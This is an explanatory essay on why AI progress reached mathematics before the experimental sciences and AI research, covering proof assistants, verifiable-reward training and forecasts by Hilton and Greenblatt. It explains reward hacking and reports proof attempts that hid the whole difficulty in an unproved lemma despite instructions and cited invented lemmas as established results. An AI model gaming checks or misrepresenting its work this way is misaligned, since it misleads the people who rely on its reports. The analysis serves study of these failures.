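# The order in which AI progress reaches the sciences: mathematics, the experimental sciences and AI research

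## What it means for AI progress to reach one science before another

AI has advanced faster in some sciences than in others. During 2026, AI systems proved many famous conjectures in mathematics, including, in November, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and had been open for 167 years. The change in mathematics was abrupt, and Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates it to around the middle of May. Biology and materials science had no comparable series of results that year.

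Researchers disagree about why AI progress reached mathematics first, and so about what comes next. Whether other fields, including AI research, follow soon may depend on whether they share whatever helped mathematics.

### Three senses of "first"

The claim that AI reached mathematics first can mean at least three things.

In the narrowest sense, a field comes first if AI performs best there on problems that someone has already posed, such as exam questions, benchmark tasks or conjectures on a list. Mathematics is easy to score this way because mathematicians keep lists of problems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used several of these lists in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), including the problems that Hilbert presented in 1900 and the much longer list that Paul Erdős left behind. METR points out that peers typically judge work in physics, chemistry and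 biology qualitatively, and that where a single number does measure progress on a problem, solutions are generally easy to validate. Some of the apparent lead of mathematics could therefore come from how easy its results are to count. METR lists data quality among the possible reasons why fields seem to differ.

The first field to be automated is the first in which AI does all the work, including choosing questions and explaining results. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Ross King, who helped build some of the first robots that plan and run their own experiments, describes systems with varying degrees of autonomy. They range from assistants that search the literature or make predictions under close human direction to what he calls AI scientists, which form, test and revise hypotheses with some specified degree of autonomy. King says that most current systems automate one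 task.

In the last sense, AI progress reaches a science when it has effects outside the field, such as new medicines, safer software or faster progress in a neighbouring science. AI can solve a field's problems without producing any of these. One example is the formal sciences, meaning mathematics and other fields whose results follow by proof. Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025) that it was unclear whether a dramatic speed-up of these sciences would dramatically change the rest of the world, because much of the work is so abstract.

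The Riemann hypothesis shows how a field can lead in one sense and trail in another. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026, found together with the company's language model, Claude. It is hard to think of a more famous problem to solve, but AI did not have to come up with the question, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. Alpöge also guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Explanation lags furthest behind, since mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but mostly do not know why. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, which is likely more than people had ever written in that language, as Williams (2026) notes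 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

AI transformed one part of biology five years before the Riemann proof. In 2021 AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, made what King calls a qualitative advance, and an associated database now gives researchers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. The problem was well posed and had obvious uses elsewhere. King does not count the advance as scientific autonomy, because people generally define the problem, select the data and set the measure of success for a predictive model of this kind.

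### The parts of a research project

A research project has roughly four steps: someone chooses a question, proposes an answer, checks it and interprets the result. Projects repeat these steps many times, and a failed check often changes the question.

The robot scientist Adam, which King and colleagues described in papers of 2004 and 2009, shows the parts of the research cycle clearly because a machine carried out most of them. Adam worked on the functions of genes in baker's yeast. Its software held background knowledge and competing hypotheses in logical form, and picked experiments whose outcomes would distinguish between the hypotheses. Laboratory robots carried out the experiments on real yeast, and the software then interpreted the measurements and revised the probability of each hypothesis. The designers had chosen the general subject, but within it the results of each experiment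 guided the choice of the next. King describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. A whole research cycle could therefore be automated before the current wave of AI, provided that the domain was narrow enough.

The physical part of Adam's work was the experiment. In an experimental science, where claims must be tested by observation or experiment, checking an answer usually requires materials and instruments, and often a wait while something grows or reacts. Proposing an answer and interpreting the results may take only thought and computation, although both depend on what somebody has managed to measure. In mathematics, all four parts can be done in a person's head or on a computer.

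AI research, the work of designing, training and improving AI systems, falls between the two. Its experiments are programs, so no one has to handle a test tube, but a large training run occupies a great many scarce and expensive chips. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes research at AI companies as typically needing either costly evaluation or a fair amount of judgment, whether in having the idea, setting up the experiments or reading the results. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.)

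Outsiders can find it difficult to tell which parts of the work behind a discovery an AI system did. Many reported discoveries began with a generic instruction and no expert advice about the problem itself. METR cautions that expertise may still have gone into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution.

### Proofs, proof assistants and the kernel

In mathematics, checking a result means checking its proof. A proof is a series of steps from axioms (starting assumptions), definitions and earlier theorems to a new claim, where each step follows from what came before by the rules of logic. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we can write the numbers as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. This proof covers infinitely many cases, which no amount of measurement could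 do.

Mathematicians usually leave out steps in published proofs that they expect a trained reader to fill in, and both writers and readers make mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and three have since been retracted because of a sign error (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). None of the three came with a computer-checkable version.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software that checks such proofs is called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean is also a programming language. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code, and the program checks whether the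 proof holds. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, stressed in Asterisk in 2025 that a proof assistant does not automatically produce proofs.

Translating ordinary mathematics into this form is called formalization, and until recently it was very laborious. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, at about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days. Shared libraries also help, because anyone can cite their theorems in a new proof without proving them again. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems.

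Lean is a large and complicated program, but it is designed so that users need to trust only one small component, the kernel. The rest of Lean turns what the user wrote into a fully explicit proof, which the kernel then checks. In principle, mistakes outside the kernel can't cause it to accept a bad proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel has to reject a bad proof on its own, even if an attacker has bypassed the other parts. The proof's author can therefore be a careful mathematician or an AI system that nobody trusts, and people can accept 17 million lines of code that none of them has read.

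The kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms. The phrase "absolute correctness" on Lean's website is a little strong, because the kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. The proof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it because of a missing check. A week-old version of the main independent checker also accepted it, because of a different bug. De Moura's team released a fix for the kernel within an hour of receiving a minimal example of the fault.

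Lean's developers have since built a new kernel, con-leche, that comes with a mathematical proof of its own consistency (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it does not cover bugs in the compiler and other software on which con-leche runs. The developers therefore also built a counterpart in a second programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to recur. The Riemann proof passed both, along with Lean's official kernel and several third-party checkers, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A false proof is unlikely to pass all these checks.

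A more ordinary problem is that a kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Lean accepts the resulting statement as well formed, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be worse, because the kernel would correctly certify a proof of the wrong statement.

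Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement, which can take a lot of work. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Xena also found that around 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code had no statement of the paper's main theorem in that code, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

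### Terms used in the debate

A *verifier* is anything that judges whether an AI's answer is right, such as a proof assistant, a suite of software tests, a human expert or a laboratory experiment. Verifiers differ greatly in speed, cost and reliability. An *easily checked task* is one whose result a verifier can judge quickly, cheaply and reliably, ideally without a person.

A *bottleneck* is the step that limits the speed of a whole research process, however fast the other steps become. Suppose a project needs one year of analysis and four years of trials. An AI system that made the analysis instantaneous would shorten the project only from five years to four, because the trials, which are the bottleneck, would still take four years.

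*Transfer* is improvement in one kind of task from training on another, for instance if practice on mathematics problems made a model better at planning experiments. How far reasoning skill transfers from mathematics was an open question when Marblestone wrote about it in Asterisk, and people still disagree about it.

*Research taste* is judgment about which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Mathematicians need it as much as experimental scientists do. One reply to Hilton's post relayed an impression from mathematicians that the hard part is often deciding what to prove, a choice that proof assistants cannot check.

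The *time horizon* of an AI system is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a time horizon of eight hours at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The figure means little without the success rate and the kind of task. In spring 2026, Redwood Research expected that by the end of the year AI systems would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on easily checked programming tasks that need few new ideas. For a 90% success rate on the same tasks, it expected a time horizon closer to hours or days.

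### Three views of the order

One view is that mathematics comes first because a machine can check its answers reliably and with little effort. Another is that all easily checked work advances together, so much of programming and parts of AI research lead alongside mathematics. A third is that experiments, measurement and institutions determine the order, however well AI systems learn to reason.

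## The case that mathematics comes first because answers are cheap to check

An AI system that can try thousands of answers and immediately learn which were right should improve faster than one that has to wait for an expert's opinion or an experiment. Proof assistants give mathematics that kind of feedback, which on this view is why AI progress reached it first.

### Hilton's forecast

Jacob Hilton turned the idea into a forecast in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, which he posted between July and October 2025. AI systems had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Hilton thought AI could plausibly be "vastly superhuman" at mathematics and other formal work for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while still doing worse than people at most white-collar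 jobs.

In Hilton's scenario, someone gives an AI a problem, stated in ordinary mathematical language, that a human mathematician could settle with about ten years' work, and the AI formally proves or disproves it within a couple of hours. He considered this a serious possibility within four to eight years, or between 2029 and 2033. Meanwhile the world economy would grow by less than 10% a year, though he thought this left plenty of room for upheaval in the labour market.

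Hilton's forecast excludes feedback from automated AI research, as well as catastrophes and coordinated slowdowns. If AI systems learned to build better AI systems, superhuman mathematics and broad automation might arrive close together. Hilton considered such feedback a very salient possibility over the forecast period, but wanted to know what would happen without it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that excluding AI research might account for much of the forecast's conclusion.

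Hilton put mathematics first mainly because its results can be verified. A problem can have a unique correct answer, and a formal proof is either valid or invalid. Researchers had reached superhuman performance with relatively little effort in board games and video games, where automatic feedback is also easy to get. Those games had other obstacles, such as getting a system to explore usefully and giving it tasks in a sensible order, but these tended to be easier to overcome. Hilton also noted that AI had gone from struggling with grade-school mathematics to an IMO gold medal in four years, and he credited much of this progress to automatic supervision.

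Training on problems with known answers can take a system only so far. To train it beyond human ability, its developers must be able to verify solutions that no human could produce. Hilton thought that two further things, plus enough scale, would probably be enough to do this. The first is a way to generate problems automatically, covering most of the mathematics that interests people and getting harder in small steps. The second is reliable formalization, so that a proof assistant can check the model's reasoning. Hilton regarded formalization as basically a coding problem and thought AI was well suited to the laborious parts. He did not expect a sudden jump once both were in place. He thought a temporary slowdown before then was possible, although he wouldn't have bet on one.

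Most jobs lack this kind of feedback. Hilton found AI's progress at managing a small business, for example, unimpressive compared with its progress in mathematics. He expected some skill to carry over from checkable tasks to other work. Where that was too slow, he expected companies to eventually pay for feedback from long real-world projects, but they might need several years to build the infrastructure to collect it. Mathematics already had essentially all the infrastructure it needed. Hilton therefore thought it quite plausible that other work would lag behind mathematics by two to five years or more.

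Hilton supported the slow half of the forecast with a calculation from revenue. AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year, which he put at around 0.01% of world output. OpenAI projected that its own revenue would grow tenfold over four years. If the whole industry's revenue grew that fast twice in a row, it would reach about 1% of world output by 2033. This calculation is the weakest part of the argument, because revenue depends on price as well as on how much work AI does. Competition could keep AI cheap even as AI took over a large share of the economy's tasks. Hilton conceded that AI companies would not capture all the value they created, but noted that the growth he had assumed was already very fast by ordinary standards.

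Hilton expected superhuman mathematics to transform the formal sciences, in which he included theoretical physics. Outside them, he thought it might matter most for cryptography, programming languages and formal verification (proving that software meets its specification), followed by experimental physics and computational chemistry. Formal results are not the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences, so he expected progress there to depend more on coding, robotics and tasks that are harder to check.

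About a year later, in the essay *The future of human mathematics*, Hilton wrote that he had, if anything, underestimated the pace. He now thinks AI will probably be superhuman at purely formal problems, such as proving theorems, before the end of the decade.

### How a check trains a model

This argument relies on a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a widely used version called group relative policy optimization in 2024.

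In this version, the model first writes several attempts at the same problem. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random. The check then gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Next, the training program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group as a whole:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Finally, the program changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

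Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success affects the model more than a common one. The calculation uses only whether each attempt succeeded, so nobody has to explain to the model what the successful attempts did right.

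If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the problem, however much computing power the attempts used. A problem is useful for training only if the model solves it on some attempts but not all.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is about 99% when p is one half, 8% when p is 1 in 100, and under 1% when p is 1 in 1,000. A famous open conjecture is therefore nearly useless as training material for a model that is far from able to prove it. The model has to start with easier problems, which is why Hilton wanted difficulty to rise in small steps.

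Software can generate such problems, at least in narrow areas. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) describes how the developers of AlphaGeometry, a system for olympiad geometry, got around a shortage of human proofs. A program worked out everything that followed from a set of starting assumptions, added new points at random, and repeated the process. It then traced each conclusion back to the steps needed to prove it, so every problem came with a proof. The paper also describes a system that practised on cases of varying difficulty from the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, a question in group theory, and solved two that classical search methods had not solved.

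An unreliable check can do more damage than no check. If all eight attempts are wrong but the checker passes one by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and training moves the model towards whatever caused the mistake. The model then gets better at passing the check without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A sound proof checker rules this out for the proof itself, although a model can still exploit a badly translated statement.

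### How a check makes search worthwhile

Checking also helps after training, when someone wants the answer to a particular problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with p = 0.001 that makes 5,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because they come from the same model and share its weaknesses. If the model has no route to the key idea, p is effectively zero, and more attempts waste money. Checking is of little use without good guesses. Computers have been checking logical statements since the 1950s, but early theorem-proving programs stalled because, as Ju and Dong explain, the number of possible lines of reasoning grows exponentially with the length of a proof. AI could do little with automatic checking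 for decades, until language models could supply good guesses.

Someone also has to pick out the right answers, and only about 5 of the 5,000 attempts are right. A checker that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept about 50 wrong answers, so an accepted answer has only a 1 in 11 chance of being right. A sound proof checker accepts only the 5 right answers.

More generally, if the model answers correctly in a fraction p of attempts and the checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is p / (p + f(1 − p)). This share is high only if f is much smaller than p. The 1% checker is fine for homework that the model gets right half the time, since 99% of accepted answers will be right. For a problem that the model solves once in a million attempts, the same checker would accept about 10,000 wrong answers for every right one.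 Harder problems therefore need more reliable checkers, so a proof assistant should help the most on open research problems.

Few other fields have anything comparable. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) rank the ways of verifying AI-generated research, with formal proof at the top, software tests and physical experiments below it, and a model's own opinion near the bottom. They cite ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers found that the language model GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it graded itself. One reply to Hilton's post added that a failed attempt in mathematics usually does no harm and can be repeated, which is true of very few real-world uses.

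### Proof search from AlphaProof to open problems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof pioneered combining reinforcement learning with Lean, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). In 2024, together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it reached silver-medal standard on that year's IMO problems. DeepMind had trained it on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variants and practised on those. Both of Hilton's ingredients therefore existed in some form before he wrote about them.

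Newer Lean systems soon did better on contests. On the 2025 Putnam, a 12-problem competition for North American undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 problems, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large-scale test of the same approach on open problems, which, unlike contest problems, have no known solutions. The system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file that states the theorem and has "sorry" in place of a proof. In Lean, "sorry" marks a gap and lets the rest of the file compile. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose language model, edits the file, Lean checks it, and any error messages go back to the model for its next edit. The search ends when no gaps are left. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old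 math problems* points out that the model therefore does not have to handle the whole chain of logic on its own.

In the most elaborate version, many copies of the model draw on a shared pool of unfinished proofs and can send individual gaps to AlphaProof. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not which of two unfinished proofs is more promising. The team therefore had a cheaper language model compare the unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and turned the results into ratings like those of chess players. The comparisons are unreliable, but they are used only to guide the search, and a proof still isn't finished until Lean accepts it.

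One problem the system solved, number 125 in an online catalogue of Erdős's problems, had been open since 1996. It concerns the sums of two whole numbers, one whose base-3 form contains only the digits 0 and 1, and one whose base-4 form contains only those digits. The system showed that for any fixed share above zero, however small, there are arbitrarily large values of N for which these sums make up less than that share of the whole numbers up to N.

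In an example run the team published, the model guessed this answer and split the proof into four parts. AlphaProof proved three of them and failed on the fourth, which contained the difficulty. The model then broke that part down further. It planned to find powers of 3 and powers of 4 that are nearly equal, and to show that the sums leave gaps near those numbers. After several more edits, AlphaProof filled in the rest in under three minutes.

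The system solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems that the team tried, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing. That figure excludes the 344 problems the system failed to solve, and nobody knew in advance which ones it could solve. The results date from May 2026, at the start of the year's run of famous proofs. The team wrote that most Erdős problems were still out of reach.

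Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of the best unsuccessful attempts. Often the model had moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a bigger one) that restated the original problem in slightly different words. It did this even when instructed not to. Other attempts relied on lemmas that the model had made up but described as established results in the literature. A busy human referee might have missed some of these gaps, but Lean flagged every one.

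People still had to check that the formal statements were correct. For problem 125 and one other, the system's first proofs used a different meaning of "density" from the intended one. After the wording was clarified, it solved both again. For the OEIS conjectures, Gemini wrote the formal statements, and the system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the right sequence. The 44 successes are those that also passed a manual review.

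The team later tried a much simpler system, with no shared pool and no AlphaProof, on the nine solved Erdős problems. It solved all nine, though it cost two to five times as much on two of the harder ones. The team had chosen these problems because the full system could solve them, so the test does not show how the simple system would have done on the other 344. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the simple system running on smaller language models solved any of the nine. All of these systems had the same perfectly reliable checker, so the difference came from the model, which is consistent with the rival view that general ability explains mathematics' lead.

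Checking is not equally easy in all areas of mathematics either. AlphaProof Nexus succeeded mostly in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Lean's library is well developed and problems often split into manageable parts. If nobody has formalized a field's basic definitions, someone has to do that first. Where the definitions exist, an attempt needs only a small budget. *OEIS Open* (2026), a follow-up on the OEIS conjectures, gave a simple agent at most $50 per conjecture on its full set of problems.

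### Checking proofs without a proof assistant

Many of the best results have come from systems that do not use a proof assistant to find proofs. One person who replied to Hilton's post strongly suspected that OpenAI and Google DeepMind won their 2025 IMO gold medals without one, and had instead trained models to check informal proofs. Human mathematicians have mostly relied on informal checking too. If it is good enough, superhuman mathematics may not require translating proofs into formal language.

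Hilton agreed that the medals had probably not come from formalization. He guessed that the training had still depended on known answers or reference solutions, which do not exist for problems beyond human ability. He also argued that AI systems are less robust than people by default and already better at using proof assistants than most mathematicians, so he expected them to turn to formal proof, though he said he was not confident.

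DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, shows how a model can learn from informal checking. DeepSeek trained one model to grade written proofs, using proofs that experts had already scored. It also trained this grader to judge whether the mistakes reported in a grading were real. The grader's scores then served as rewards for a model that writes proofs. As the proof-writing model improved, DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the combined results as new training data, so experts no longer had to score every proof. The system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper.

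Repeated grading can make up for an unreliable grader only to the extent that the grader's mistakes are independent. If they were fully independent, a grader that wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs would accept only one in a million three times in a row. But a grader that misses a subtle gap once will probably miss it again, especially if it learned from much the same data as the model that wrote the proof. It is hard to know how reliable such a grader is on problems that nobody has solved.

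Researchers have started to combine informal discovery with formal checking. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that reasons in ordinary language, solved an Erdős problem from 1980 about whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a separate AI system that turned the resulting paper into a complete Lean proof of 8,513 lines. It did the same for a second paper, and together the two papers cover four Erdős problems. The system received the exact statements to prove along with each paper, so it did not have to settle what the theorems meant. Even so, this is very close to the translation step Hilton thought was missing, and it worked on research papers less than a year after he wrote.

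Formally checking a proof after it is written is still useful. The three OpenAI papers retracted over a sign error had no Lean version, and Tsoukalas and colleagues argue that AI-generated informal proofs need careful validation by experts. With a proof assistant, those experts can at least identify which proofs are worth their time.

Because informal checking has succeeded, Hilton's argument cannot rest on proof assistants alone, but it can still rest on the nature of proofs. Everything a reader needs to judge a proof is on the page or in earlier work that the proof cites, and a mistake is a particular step that does not follow. With an experimental paper, even a perfect reader can't tell from the text whether a sample was contaminated. These properties of proofs help informal graders in mathematics, though they would also help with other work that can be judged from the page, including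 a lot of software.

### Deciding what to prove

Many mathematicians object that proving theorems was never the hardest or most important part of their work. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether research speeds up if AI makes it easier to find a lemma in a paper but no easier to have a good idea. Collas (2026) goes further in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describing theorems, proofs and refutations as the part of mathematics that can be counted, a residue of work whose real product is human understanding. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, distinguishes generating and verifying a proof from digesting it, a stage that the mathematician Terence Tao describes as "subjective and human-paced".

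Litt was speaking in early 2026, before most of that year's proofs, and proving a long-standing conjecture usually takes a good idea. A proof checker indirectly selects for good ideas about how to prove something, because only an approach that works leads to a valid proof. But it doesn't help with choosing what to prove, since a dull theorem passes as easily as a deep one.

This objection doesn't refute Hilton's forecast, because his definition starts with a problem that someone has already chosen. He had also noted that it is hard to see how a purely formal system could capture mathematicians' sense of which problems are interesting. But the objection does limit how much of mathematics the forecast covers. Hilton makes a similar distinction in his 2026 essay. He thinks AI will eventually surpass people at building theories and explaining mathematics too, but his prediction for the end of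 this decade is only about formal problems.

Other mathematicians expect the remaining advantage to disappear soon. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that month that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI, for its article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do", which includes choosing questions.

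Computers can already do a little of the choosing. One of the conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus proved was posed in 1996 by Graffiti, a program that generates conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines). In an optimization problem, the team left part of the method blank, and AlphaProof Nexus searched for a good choice and a proof at the same time. It found a new setting with a faster guaranteed rate than the one already known. The search worked because the goal of a faster rate was clear. Most questions about which theory to develop have no such score. Ju and Dong similarly argue that systems that use a scoring function to search for mathematical objects find record-breaking examples but do not develop the concepts that connect one area to another.

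Even a well-known problem can need a person to clarify it. Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two particular collections of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus settled a version in which the functions take real values, and Green then told the team that he had meant complex values. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample for that version, the team formalized it, and the system proved it correct. The checker worked properly both times, but it could not detect that the first version was not the one Green intended.

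Mathematicians have long rewarded the work that is easiest to judge. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, complains that the best jobs go to people who prove the hardest theorems, while definitions earn nothing and explanatory writing counts against its author. AI systems have also advanced fastest at proving theorems. This is some evidence for Hilton's explanation, because the same models, working within a single field, improved first at the task whose results are easiest to check. The evidence would be stronger if anyone could measure AI's progress at choosing questions accurately enough to be sure that it has been slower.

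## The case that all easily checked work advances together, including parts of AI research

Computers can check both proofs and software. If a program is meant to sort lists, a second program can run it on thousands of lists and check whether each comes out in order. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, sees mathematics as one of many kinds of easily checked work on which AI is advancing quickly. Some of that work is part of AI research, so he thinks AI could speed up its own development before it can do most jobs.

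### Greenblatt's reply to Hilton

In his reply to *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Greenblatt agreed that Hilton's forecast was plausible. He agreed more strongly with a weaker version, in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but cannot yet automate all of AI research. But he thought an AI that was superhuman at everything easy to check could also do a lot of coding and some small-scale research, and that there was a decent chance its skills would extend well beyond that. He thought that automating all research engineering, the programming side of AI research, might make AI progress about three times as fast. Automating it would require AI to perform strongly on some tasks outside the formal sciences.

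Hilton answered that he expected easily checked software tasks to stay close to mathematics, with most of the economy's work further behind. He left AI research for another discussion. The two therefore largely agree about which tasks come first, but they differ on whether those tasks make up enough of AI research to make everything else advance sooner.

Another reader of Hilton's post argued that programming has to advance with mathematics because of the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic that matches statements with types of program, and proofs with programs of those types. By this argument, a superhuman mathematician is almost by definition a superhuman programmer, at least in languages that resemble mathematics. That seems too strong, because the correspondence helps only if someone has written down exactly what the program should do, and most software has no such specification.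 Developers usually rely on tests, and a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input nobody tried.

### How a cheap check helps twice

Greenblatt set out his view at length in an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, after AI agents had done better on large software projects than he expected. He wrote that he had not properly accounted for easy checks being useful both to developers, who can use them to train the model and compare training methods, and to the model itself, which can use them while doing the task.

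An agent building a program can start by writing tests. It then writes code, runs the tests, fixes what failed and runs them again, for days if necessary. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a test eventually fails and exposes it. The tests may contain mistakes, but several agents can write them separately, or one agent can improve them as it works.

Tests that catch mistakes could let a model complete much longer projects. Suppose the model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of a project's steps. It will get through 69 steps about half the time, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. If tests catch 90% of the mistakes and the model repairs those, only 0.1% of steps go fatally wrong, and the model gets through 693 steps about half the time. If tests catch 99% of the mistakes, that rises to about 6,900 steps.

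An AI that noticed and repaired every mistake could work on a project of any length, so beyond some point each doubling of the time horizon should be easier than the one before. Greenblatt thinks that, for this reason, time horizons on easily checked tasks are already growing faster than exponentially.

The calculation explains only part of Greenblatt's forecast. With a constant error rate, the time horizon at 90% success would be about a seventh of the horizon at 50%. Greenblatt expected a far larger difference, with hours to days at 90% and years to decades at 50%. He attributes most of this difference to variation between tasks. A model may succeed nearly every time on one huge project and fail nearly every time on a different project that would take a person only a week.

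### Three tiers of tasks

Greenblatt sorts tasks by who can check them. The top tier contains software tasks that the AI can easily check for itself as it works. The middle tier contains tasks that developers can readily check for training or evaluation but the AI cannot easily check while doing them, such as an exam with a secret answer key. The bottom tier contains tasks that are hard for anyone to check, such as judging whether a research direction is promising.

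His impression, which he did not support with measurements, was that AI's performance drops much more between the top and middle tiers than between the middle and bottom ones. If he is right, the difference between the top and middle tiers must come mainly from the model's ability to check its own work, because developers can train a model on automatic rewards in both. Formal proof has the advantages of the top tier, since a model can run Lean as often as needed, and this would help explain why mathematics leads.

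Tasks also differ in how much they depend on new ideas. Software made of many small parts suits a cycle of testing and repair, but this approach is harder to use for software that relies on clever algorithms or has to coordinate many processes at once. Greenblatt's boldest claims therefore cover only easily checked software tasks that need few ideas beyond those already on the internet. Research mathematics fits this description poorly because finding a proof often takes a new idea, even though checking one is easy. His argument therefore gave less reason to expect the famous proofs of 2026 than to expect progress on those software tasks.

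### Greenblatt's evidence

Greenblatt's main comparison uses the time horizons that METR measures on its own suite of tasks. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the model would succeed half the time. Greenblatt estimated that in early 2026 this horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks needing few new ideas as on METR's suite. He had expected about 4 times, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, he estimated that the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's suite.

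The ratios can be converted into time using the time horizon on METR's suite, which doubled roughly every three and a half months during 2025. At that rate, a factor of 20 equals about 15 months of progress and a factor of 4 about 7 months. Ordinary work at AI companies would be another four to six months behind. Easily checked software would therefore lead that work by a little more than a year and a half, assuming that all these kinds of work improve at the same rate.

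The factor of 20 is a rough guess. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's task suite at the time. Twenty times 16 hours is 320 hours, or eight working weeks. Greenblatt's range for the easily checked tasks was wider, from a month to several years.

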